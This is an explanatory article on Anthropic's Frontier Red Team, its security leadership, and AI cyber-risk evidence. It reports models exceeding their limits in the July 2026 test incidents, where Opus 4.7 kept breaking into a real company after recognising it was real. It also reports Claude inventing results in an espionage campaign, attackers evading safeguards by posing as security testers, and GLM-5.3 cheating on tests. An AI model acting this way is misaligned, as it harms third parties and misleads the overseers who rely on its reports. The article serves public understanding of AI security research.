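# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and security leadership: Logan Graham and Jason Clinton

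## Who leads Anthropic's red-teaming and security, and since when?

Vitaly Gudanets, who previously held the same job at Netflix, became chief information security officer (CISO) of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, in 2025. He replaced Jason Clinton, the company's first CISO, who stayed on as his deputy. Articles and conference programmes from before the change still give Clinton's old title. Logan Graham leads the Frontier Red Team, the research group that tests whether Anthropic's models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act dangerously on their own. He says he has led it since November 2022.

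### What the two jobs are

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do harm or fail, as an adversary would. Graham's team does this to AI models to learn what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a project in which the team had Claude scan the code of the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities, then tested whether it could work out, without human help, how to exploit them. The second step is a better measure of danger because a list of flaws is as useful to the people who repair a browser as to those who attack it, whereas a working exploit gives an attacker most of what an attack requires.

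Timing matters too. In July 2026 Graham argued that the most important thing is to find out what can go wrong before a company releases its models and agents, in an interview that forms the basis of Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions.)

The team now builds defences as well as looking for dangers. Anthropic's web page *Frontier Red Team* describes the mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and "prototyping defenses against them", and lists cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems as its fields. Biology is not listed, although Graham says he has led biosecurity projects; it presumably falls under national security. The work on show in November 2026 included a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software whose maintainers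 opt in, and a study of what the Chinese model GLM-5.3 means for the spread of advanced hacking skills.

Anthropic also uses "red-teaming" for the narrower task of attacking the filters that stand between a finished model and its users. One of its safety goals for 2026 was to develop an in-house method of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outside hackers it pays to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met that goal on October 6, 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with the results of paid contests run between April and September against its biological-weapons filters. The two kinds of red-teaming overlap, and Graham told Fox Business that teams like his have a critical part in stress-testing guardrails. But testing whether a filter holds reveals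 little about what the model behind it could do if someone stole it.

Anthropic's security organisation works to prevent theft of the company's model weights, and protects what the company holds against outsiders, its own staff and, increasingly, the models. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and they are the asset that sets an AI company apart from other software firms. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model. He said the delay was partly to improve the security around the weights and that no security incident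 had prompted it.

The threat from models is newer. On July 30, 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their full ability, and a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Measuring dangerous abilities can therefore create a security problem itself if the test environment is not properly contained.

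Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, connects the two jobs by linking what the company's models can do to the protections it must have. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections once a model reaches them, or once Anthropic can no longer show that it hasn't. It groups the required safeguards and security into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), such as ASL-2 and ASL-3. Other developers have since adopted similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, all voluntary in origin. These policies commit the companies to evaluate their models for severe risks and to address those risks with information security, deployment limits and accountability measures. METR is a research organisation that itself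 evaluates AI models.

This makes the security team dependent on the Frontier Red Team's assessments. If the red team underestimates a model's dangers, the weights may get less protection than they need. Even when the assessment is right, Anthropic can't properly protect a model it knows is dangerous if security has fallen behind.

### Logan Graham and the Frontier Red Team

Graham worked in government before joining Anthropic, and researched machine learning before that. He studied economics at the University of British Columbia, then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship in 2015 and completed a doctorate in engineering science there in 2020. His thesis was on causality and interpretability in machine learning. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces its outputs. During his doctorate, he was also the first hire on a project combining machine learning with biology at X, Google's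 laboratory for speculative projects.

From July 2020 to July 2022 he was a special adviser to the UK Prime Minister. He describes himself as the lead adviser on artificial intelligence, research funding, technology security and data policy, and says he conceived and wrote the country's National AI Strategy and oversaw its biosecurity and defence AI strategies, though many officials shared this work. Four months later he took up the same subjects at Anthropic, working on AI as a security question for governments, with biology as one of the main concerns.

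Graham gives his title as "head" for the whole period since November 2022, as people commonly do with a job that grew around them. That date is best read as the month he joined, with the team and probably the title following later. He says that he built the team, and that he designed, directed and built the first system for testing whether the most advanced models might present national-security risks. Anthropic was less than two years old in November 2022 and, by its own account, needed two years to release its first commercial model, so a red team can have had little to test before a release.

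The team has stayed small. It had grown to 11 people by December 2024, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites, which summarised a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner. When Graham testified before the US Congress a year later, he said it had 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors. The only later figure is from March 2026, when The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that the team and two other research groups had about 30 people between them. Anthropic said it was expanding all three, so the team may well be larger now. Headcount understates the effort, because contractors supply expertise that a team of this size could not keep on staff, and the models do part of the searching.

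Fortune (2025) called Graham's team unique among AI companies in having a mandate both to evaluate models and to publicise the results widely. In August 2025, team member Keane Lucas, a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, presented Claude's hacking abilities at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

### Jason Clinton and the change of CISO

Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google, where he had worked on ChromeOS and Android Pay. In his last job there, he worked on the security of the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser and dealt with advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups, often working for a state, that break into a network and stay there unnoticed for months. Chrome attracts such groups because it has an enormous number of users. The experience was relevant to Anthropic because these groups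 are the most likely to steal model weights.

A biography published by OASIS, a standards body whose board he ran for in 2025, lists his responsibilities as detection and response (noticing intrusions and dealing with them), compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT. They also include promoting the security organisation's work on the RSP, so that the company has suitable safeguards in place as it develops and releases models. Physical security matters because someone with physical access to a machine can often get round its software protections.

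It is unclear how much of this he still runs. The software company Databricks lists him as "Deputy CISO" among the speakers at its 2026 conference, and its biography of him repeats the older description of his duties almost word for word. The title is good evidence, but the list of duties is weaker because it may date from his years as CISO. A deputy can run daily operations, run a few special projects, or stand in for the CISO in public, and Anthropic has not explained which of these Clinton does.

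Gudanets spent almost 13 years at Google, overlapping with Clinton for much of that time, and became vice president of security engineering there. He moved to Netflix as CISO in November 2021. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that when he was appointed at Anthropic, he wrote that he would work to "strengthen our security posture" and protect the company's research. It also noted that earlier the same year, the security researcher Elad Beber had found bugs in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that let him read sensitive files, bypass permission prompts and escape the tool's sandbox. Nothing indicates that the bugs caused the change in leadership. Anthropic was recruiting across its security teams at the time, and companies that grow this fast often hire a more senior executive above the founding head of a department.

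The handover took place between May and November 2025, but the exact month is unconfirmed because neither of the two main reports of it is dated. Clinton was still CISO on April 23, 2025, when Nolan (2025) quoted him under that title in *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away*. In *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*, Hill places the appointment after Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. Hill also writes that Gudanets had been at Netflix for nearly four years, and the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, where he was a speaker, gives November 2021 as his start there. "Nearly four years" suggests the later part of the range, from about August on.

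### Who answers to whom

Different executives oversee testing and security. The Frontier Red Team used to be part of the company's policy organization under Jack Clark, the co-founder whom Fortune described in September 2025 as head of policy. On March 11, 2026, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, a unit that studies the effects of powerful AI on society, and moved the red team into it together with the groups that study Claude's real-world use and its effects on the economy. Clark leads the Institute under a new title, Head of Public Benefit. In the same announcement, Anthropic said public policy had gone to a separate team under Sarah Heck, so Graham's team left the policy department but stayed under Clark. Anthropic has not said whether Graham reports to Clark directly or through someone else.

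Jen Weedon, who studies red-teaming at Columbia University's IGP, pointed out in the Fortune article that a red team's position in the organisation chart shapes its incentives (cited in IGP, 2025). A team inside the product organisation would feel pressure not to delay a release. Graham's team faces less of that pressure, but it reports to an executive whose job is to tell the world about AI's risks, and dramatic findings serve that purpose better than dull ones. Separating the team from Heck's department loosens its tie to lobbying, but the incentive remains because the Institute's stated goal is also to report what Anthropic learns. The obvious remedy is to have outsiders check the team's results.

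Security is part of the engineering organisation that Anthropic gave Rahul Patil, formerly of the payments company Stripe, when it appointed him chief technology officer. The organisation also covers product, computing power, infrastructure, inference (the running of finished models) and data science. A TechCrunch report preserved by the Longterm Wiki dates the news to October 2, 2025, within a few months of Gudanets's arrival. Anthropic did not state that the CISO reports directly to Patil, though this structure makes it likely. The structure helps because most protections for model weights have to go into the infrastructure that Patil's engineers build. The drawback is that one executive has to balance those protections against the speed of all the other work he oversees.

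The July 2026 interview is the latest source confirming Graham in his post, and the 2026 conference listing is the latest confirming Clinton as deputy. There are no known later appointments to any of the three posts, so the table shows who held them as of December 2026.

| Person | Post | Since | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham | Head of the Frontier Red Team | November 2022, by his own dating | In post |
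| Jason Clinton | CISO | April 2023 | Between May and November 2025 |
| Jason Clinton | Deputy CISO | Between May and November 2025 | In post |
| Vitaly Gudanets | CISO | Between May and November 2025 | In post |

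## What has Logan Graham said about national-security risk, and what supports it?

Graham argues that AI models are becoming useful to hackers, and perhaps to people who want biological weapons, faster than governments and companies are preparing for it. The evidence on hacking is strong and comes partly from outside Anthropic. The evidence on biology is weaker because most of it comes from small trials Anthropic ran itself.

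### Early warnings in 2025

In March 2025, Graham's team at Anthropic published *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, based on a year of testing across four model releases. The team concluded that models were showing "early warning" signs of rapid progress in cybersecurity and biology but did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security.

The cyber results came mostly from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden information. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set of challenges written for high-school students to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, compared with about 5 percent for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. The team also wrote new challenges to make sure Claude had not seen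 the answers in training.

A real intrusion is harder than these exercises because the attacker has to explore a network and chain many steps together. The team therefore worked with Carnegie Mellon University to test Claude on simulated networks of about 50 machines. Claude failed alone, but with Incalmo, a set of tools the researchers had built for the purpose, it reproduced an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit-reporting agency. Claude had failed partly because it lacked suitable software, and an attacker could build such software too.

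In biology, Claude overtook leading virologists within a year on a test of solving common laboratory problems. The team also ran a small study of uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task. Novices with Claude wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than novices with only the internet, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The study tested written plans, so it provides little evidence about whether the same people could have done the laboratory work.

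Anthropic had been much less sure of this a month earlier. *The Most Disruptive Company in the World* (TIME, 2026) reports that five members of the team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, in February 2025 when they learned that a controlled trial had suggested the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours going through the results in a hotel room and still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic held the release for 10 days until it was satisfied. Graham remembered it as "a fun and interesting day", but he also said that people who grew up in peaceful times wrongly assume "there's a room full of adults who know how to fix it".

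The people involved gave this account a year after the event. It is consistent with the March report, which describes some uplift from the same model. The account also shows that a bad test result could delay a launch, if only briefly.

The March report had warned that Anthropic's models were getting closer to the capability threshold for stronger safeguards. Two months later, the company launched Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model had done better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons in internal tests. The company's chief scientist said that such models might be able to help a would-be terrorist, and Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that danger.

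Evidence from real use came later and is ambiguous. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked a request for help with a grant application (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Because ordinary scientists also write grant applications, the case is better evidence that dangerous research is hard to tell from legitimate research than that someone was building a weapon.

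### The espionage campaign

Graham made his most detailed public statement on December 17, 2025, when he testified to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. The testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He described what Anthropic believed was the first documented case of a successful, highly autonomous espionage campaign that relied on misusing AI models.

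Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Graham attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. The group attacked about 30 targets, including foreign governments and global companies, and breached a handful of them.

A human operator chose the targets. Claude then surveyed several of them at once, looked for weaknesses with widely available tools, and tried to break in and identify valuable information. The attackers got past its safeguards partly by pretending the work was legitimate security testing. They also split the work among many accounts so that each piece looked harmless on its own.

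Graham estimated that Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the work. He also said, as a preliminary comparison, that the attackers got the output of a 10-person team with one human manager. The percentage is a share of the campaign's tasks, according to his written statement, so it doesn't measure how independently Claude worked. People still made the most important decisions. Claude needed human approval to move from surveying a target to attacking it, to use stolen credentials and to decide what data to take.

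Graham also conceded that Claude often invented results, such as credentials that did not work or successes that had not happened, so the operators had to spend time checking its results. He conceded, too, that the campaign used no fundamentally new attack techniques. The attackers therefore gained speed and scale from AI, which is a narrower claim than many people took from the percentage.

Several security researchers doubted the evidence when Anthropic first published its account in November 2025. Their main complaint was that the account left out technical indicators, such as network addresses and traces of the software used, that would let other defenders check it. Graham testified that Anthropic had collected such indicators, taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. People outside the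 company have therefore probably seen some of the evidence, but the public cannot check it.

The attribution to China needs such evidence most. Graham cited the infrastructure that the attackers used to hide, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and working hours that followed the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Hours and holidays are weak evidence because a careful group can imitate them. The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but its details are not public.

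The broader claim, that attackers had begun to use AI in live operations, has better support. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president who testified at the same hearing, said Google's analysts had found attackers using a new kind of malicious software that calls on AI models while it runs. He called this "still nascent". Anthropic has also become more open since then. Its September 2026 report on misuse included samples of the malicious code and prompts it had found, as Ortutay noted.

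Graham asked Congress and industry for four things:

- Rapid government testing of models for abilities that matter to national security, with a firm legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests Claude before release under a voluntary agreement.
- Stronger channels for AI developers and the government to share signs of misuse, like those that already serve critical infrastructure.
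- Investment in models and tools for cyber defenders.
- Continued limits on China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

Graham used the campaign to argue for the chip controls. He said the attackers had chosen an American model because it was the best available, which let Anthropic see them and shut them out. If Chinese developers could train models just as good, he warned, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." He also warned that many models then on the market could soon carry out a similar attack, and repeated Anthropic's forecast that AI might amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

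### Mythos Preview and a five-month head start

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It needed far less help than earlier Claude models. A year earlier, Claude had needed the Incalmo tools to get through a simulated network, and the spies who used Claude in September 2025 had built their own framework to direct it.

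Graham told Fox Business that this discovery led his team to look for a different way to release the model. The result was Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access before anyone else so they could repair their systems. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Graham called the project "a major success" and praised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for thinking about which repairs should come first and how to distribute them quickly.

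The figure of 10,000 is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws were repaired or how serious they were. The next attacker with a similar model could still exploit any unpatched flaw. The project's value therefore depends on how much defenders repaired before such a model arrived.

About five months later, in September 2026, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also strong at building complete exploits. Anyone can download the model's weights. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

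Anthropic has an interest in finding a competitor's model dangerous, so outside results matter. CAISI had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work in its September 17 assessment. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security firm. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models. Completing 3 of 13 scenarios, when one success was enough to count, suggests a real but unreliable ability. Irregular also runs tests for Anthropic, so CAISI's assessment is the more independent of the two.

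Graham warned that the ability would spread, and GLM-5.3 shows that it has. Jason Clinton has made his own forecast about this danger. GLM-5.3 fits less well with the argument about chips, because a Chinese developer came close to Mythos Preview within months despite American controls meant to hold such companies back. Graham could fairly reply that this would have happened sooner without the controls, and nothing published so far settles the question. He was right about visibility, because attackers who run their own copy of a model leave no trace in Anthropic's systems.

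### The July 2026 testing incidents

Graham briefed members of Congress in May 2026 and called for industry-wide standards in his Fox Business interview on July 23. He wanted companies to work out with government how to test models, and to publish what they learn so that people know a model is safe before its release. This was also company policy, as Anthropic (2026) had proposed in its June *Advanced AI Framework* that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, and disclose results and incidents.

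He also said in the interview that he worried about models breaking out of containment, and that threats seen in research might soon appear in the real world. This had already happened at OpenAI, which had disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On the day of Graham's interview, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber tests for similar incidents.

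Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found the three break-ins it disclosed on July 30, the earliest of them from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the details. In each case, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in an environment that Irregular had supplied. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Anthropic's instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

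| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran; used credentials stolen from a security company to go further | Considered that the internet might be real, then wrongly concluded that it was a simulation |
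| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had also missed them for up to three months, and might never have looked without OpenAI's disclosure.

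Anthropic blamed itself and its partner for not checking the internet connections before the tests, not watching the runs as they happened, and not reviewing the records thoroughly afterwards. It also said the instructions should have made clear which systems were off limits. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. It promised wider continuous monitoring of test records, better tools for investigating them, and stricter checks on outside suppliers.

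Anthropic first judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That was too generous to the models. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real, and Anthropic later also faulted the models' behaviour. The newest model behaved best, which is encouraging, but Anthropic cautioned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

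The incidents support Graham's warning about containment, but they also weaken any argument for leaving the testing to the companies. In August, Fortune (2026) pointed out how much the public has to trust developers that report such events voluntarily and supply the only account of them. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts. That would meet part of the criticism, though Anthropic would still be choosing its reviewer.

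### Telling the government first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

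This follows the reasoning behind Glasswing, which is to warn the people who can repair a system before potential attackers find out. It also means that outsiders can check very little. There was some confirmation in this case, as The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency had found the discovery new and valid after a briefing from the US.

There is no public evidence that Graham's team took part. Its involvement is plausible because the team works on cryptography, and Anthropic lists *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, about a common digital signature method, among the team's recent papers. But other researchers at the company could have done the work.

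### Do the warnings serve Anthropic?

Critics say that Anthropic gains from frightening people. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner published *Security expert: Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI are pure hype*. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators made the charge more carefully, telling the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, when a reputation for powerful models and responsible management would have been especially valuable.

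Graham is open about publicity being part of his job. He told Fortune in 2025 that the task included finding the risks quickly and "telling the world about them". This may give him a motive to exaggerate, but it does not make his warnings false, and CAISI's findings on GLM-5.3 are hard to reconcile with the claim that they are "pure hype". Some of the disclosures were also embarrassing, especially the July incidents, which the victims contacted by then had not noticed.

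A dangerous product can also be bad for business. In mid-2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had lifted the restrictions by the time of Graham's July interview. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own warnings contributed to the suspension, but the episode shows that a government that believes such warnings can cut off access to a company's models.

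The lobbying charge is harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation that Dario Amodei wants rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply, which would shut out start-ups and open-source models. Anthropic's communications chief denied that Amodei had said anything of the kind, calling the claim "Complete and utter nonsense". The June framework's testing requirements target the most capable models, so most start-ups would be exempt, but the developer of a powerful open-weight model might not be.

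Graham's own requests differ in how plainly they serve Anthropic's commercial interest. Government testing would expose Anthropic's models to the same scrutiny as everyone else's, and shared intelligence would also help its rivals. Of the four requests, chip controls serve that interest most plainly because they directly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They may still be good policy, but the evidence on them since his testimony is also the most open to dispute.

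## What has Jason Clinton said about stolen models and AI-driven attacks?

Since 2023 Jason Clinton has argued that whoever steals a model's weights gets the whole result of its training, so Anthropic must protect them above everything else it owns. He has also warned that AI will let attackers find and exploit weaknesses much faster, so everyone else has to fix them faster. He has usually been right about the direction of events, but his dates have been less reliable. In June 2026 he predicted that open-weight models would be capable of advanced hacking in seven to ten months, but one came close to matching Claude Mythos Preview about two months later.

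### Protecting "that one file"

In a late 2023 interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Clinton said he probably spent almost half his time protecting "that one file", a terabyte or so of data that held Claude's weights. Anthropic then had about 300 employees, and he was one of three senior leaders who reported directly to Dario Amodei.

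The file is so valuable because it is the product of everything that went into training, including computing power, prepared data and research on algorithms, none of which a thief has to supply. Rand, a research organisation whose report on securing weights VentureBeat covered in the same article, suggested that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer used to train it.

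Clinton said Anthropic worried more about proliferation than about protecting its intellectual property, which people often assumed was its concern. He named opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and well-resourced state operations as possible thieves. States are the most plausible because they can combine several methods of attack and supply the hardware to run a stolen model.

He did not mention employees. Rand had found 40 distinct attack methods, and some of them, such as physical access and using existing credentials, are easiest for someone who already works at the company. OpenAI had written about safeguards against insiders that October. TechSpot reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI engineer faced charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

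Some of the experts VentureBeat interviewed thought the effort was pointless. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said it was "too late" to worry about leaks because open-source developers were catching up quickly. Clinton agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the biggest risks, and concluded that governments should regulate the most advanced models first.

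Falcon's argument is stronger now, at least for hacking. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that the incentive to steal the company's weights had gone up significantly. An attacker who can download GLM-5.3 has less reason to steal Mythos Preview. Theft still matters for any model that is well ahead of the open ones, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

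Clinton also predicted in the interview that attackers would find vulnerabilities far more easily, and that in "a year, maybe two years" everyone would go from planning for Patch Tuesday, the monthly date on which Microsoft releases its fixes, to patching every day. That put the change at the end of 2025 at the latest, which was too early. In June 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), he was still urging organisations to patch faster. But the pressure he foresaw did arrive. Project Glasswing alone gave software companies more than 10,000 vulnerabilities to deal with.

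### AI employees with their own passwords

In April 2025 Clinton said in an Axios interview, *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*, that Anthropic expected AI "virtual employees" to appear on company networks within a year. Most agents at the time did one specific task, such as responding to an alert about a phishing email. A virtual employee would have its own memories, role in the company, account and password, and much more freedom than these agents.

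This would cause problems for identity and access management, which controls who can log in and what each account can access. Companies have generally been able to assume that an important account belongs to a person they can question and, if necessary, dismiss. Clinton said nobody had worked out how to secure an AI employee's account, how much network access to give it, or who should be responsible for its actions.

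Clinton gave the example of an AI employee that hacks the system where a company merges and tests new code, to help it finish a task. A person who did this would be punished, but Clinton asked "who's responsible for an agent that was running for a couple of weeks" before it got to that point. He wanted tools that show what an AI account is doing, and a new way of classifying accounts that includes AI workers.

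He returned to the subject that year in his statement as a candidate for the board of OASIS. He wrote that existing standards could not adequately handle non-human identities, and called for standards for AI agents and ways to audit their work. IT Revolution's *Jason Clinton* page also lists a 2025 talk in Las Vegas on identity and access in a "Post-Human Workforce".

The forecast came partly true. Agents did become capable of long, independent work, as the September 2025 espionage campaign had shown. It is unclear how many companies had given an AI its own role and password by April 2026. The spread of agents does not by itself confirm Clinton's prediction, because an agent can also work through its user's account. Standards were behind. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, was still proposing a way to identify agents through the internet's domain-name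 system, Converge Digest reported.

Clinton's example has proved more accurate than his timing. In the testing incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company to finish a task, as he had described, although the task was a test rather than a job. Anthropic also had to answer his question about responsibility, and it blamed itself and its supplier.

### Seven to ten months

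In a keynote at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco in June 2026, Clinton, by then deputy CISO, warned that advanced hacking abilities could reach open-weight models within 7 to 10 months. Counted from June 24, when Converge Digest published its account, that means late January to late April 2027.

The same account also describes the figure differently, as Anthropic's estimate of how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in advanced hacking. With a lag of 7 to 10 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, comparable open-weight models would arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. On either reading, defenders could expect to have until at least November 2026.

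They had until about the end of August. Zhipu AI, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, announced GLM-5.3 that month and released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Clinton's forecast was still closer than that of his colleague Jack Clark. In April, Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) quoted Clark as saying that Chinese open-source models would have these abilities within a year and a half. Clark's statement allowed for an earlier arrival, but anyone who planned on having the full year and a half would have been badly unprepared.

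The reasoning behind Clinton's forecast may explain part of its error. He said Mythos Preview's hacking skill was an unintended result of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to improve its general coding, so every major model would eventually reach a similar level. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Such targeted training can produce the skill sooner than general coding training does.

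### How close the open models came

Whether GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview depends on the measure. When Anthropic released its results for Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for building exploits was hard enough to measure the model's full ability. Anthropic instead had the model search for unknown vulnerabilities and build exploits for them. This was a good demonstration, but it produced no score to compare later models against. Researchers working with Anthropic then produced two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

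The most useful comparison is how often each model built a complete exploit. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. By this measure, the ability Clinton warned about had arrived. Fasano and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their report for the Frontier Red Team.

GLM-5.3 does less well on a broader measure, an index of cyber ability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from combined results. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The index therefore suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up overall, and that Clinton's figure of 7 to 10 months for the lag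 was only slightly too long.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, is harder to classify. Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above the 33 percent that its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

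The 81 percent and GLM-5.3's much lower rate of 50 exploits in 410 attempts probably measure different things, since a model can evidently earn a respectable score for partial progress without finishing a single exploit. In American and British government tests, reported in TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench but never ran arbitrary code on the target in 41 tasks. The most capable models in the comparison did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

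Moonshot probably used the same benchmark as the governments, since its 33 percent for Kimi K3 is so close to their 32 percent. If so, the new model's 81 percent is a large improvement over Kimi K3, but it doesn't show how often the new model completes an attack. Z.ai also reports partial progress on ExploitBench, giving credit for everything the model achieved on a task across three revisions, according to its model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026). The two companies' ExploitBench scores can be compared if they used the same settings, but neither should be compared with a count of complete exploits.

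GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, beating two leading American models, but that result is no better as a test of Clinton's forecast. Axios describes CyberGym as a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which comes before building an exploit.

Cheating casts some doubt on benchmark scores. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model violated instructions in some of Irregular's tests. These tests were separate from the multi-stage attacks in which it succeeded, so the cheating does not undermine that result. Z.ai evidently knew of the problem, because it tried to prevent cheating during ExploitBench by restricting which websites the model could visit.

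Carrying out an attack also takes more than building an exploit. In the government tests, published by NIST, the American standards agency, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro may do better, but that can't be inferred from its ExploitBench score.

Moonshot's decision to cut the data is still encouraging. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Restoring a skill the model never fully learned should take more work than that. But Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until it released the weights, which it had promised to do by November 4.

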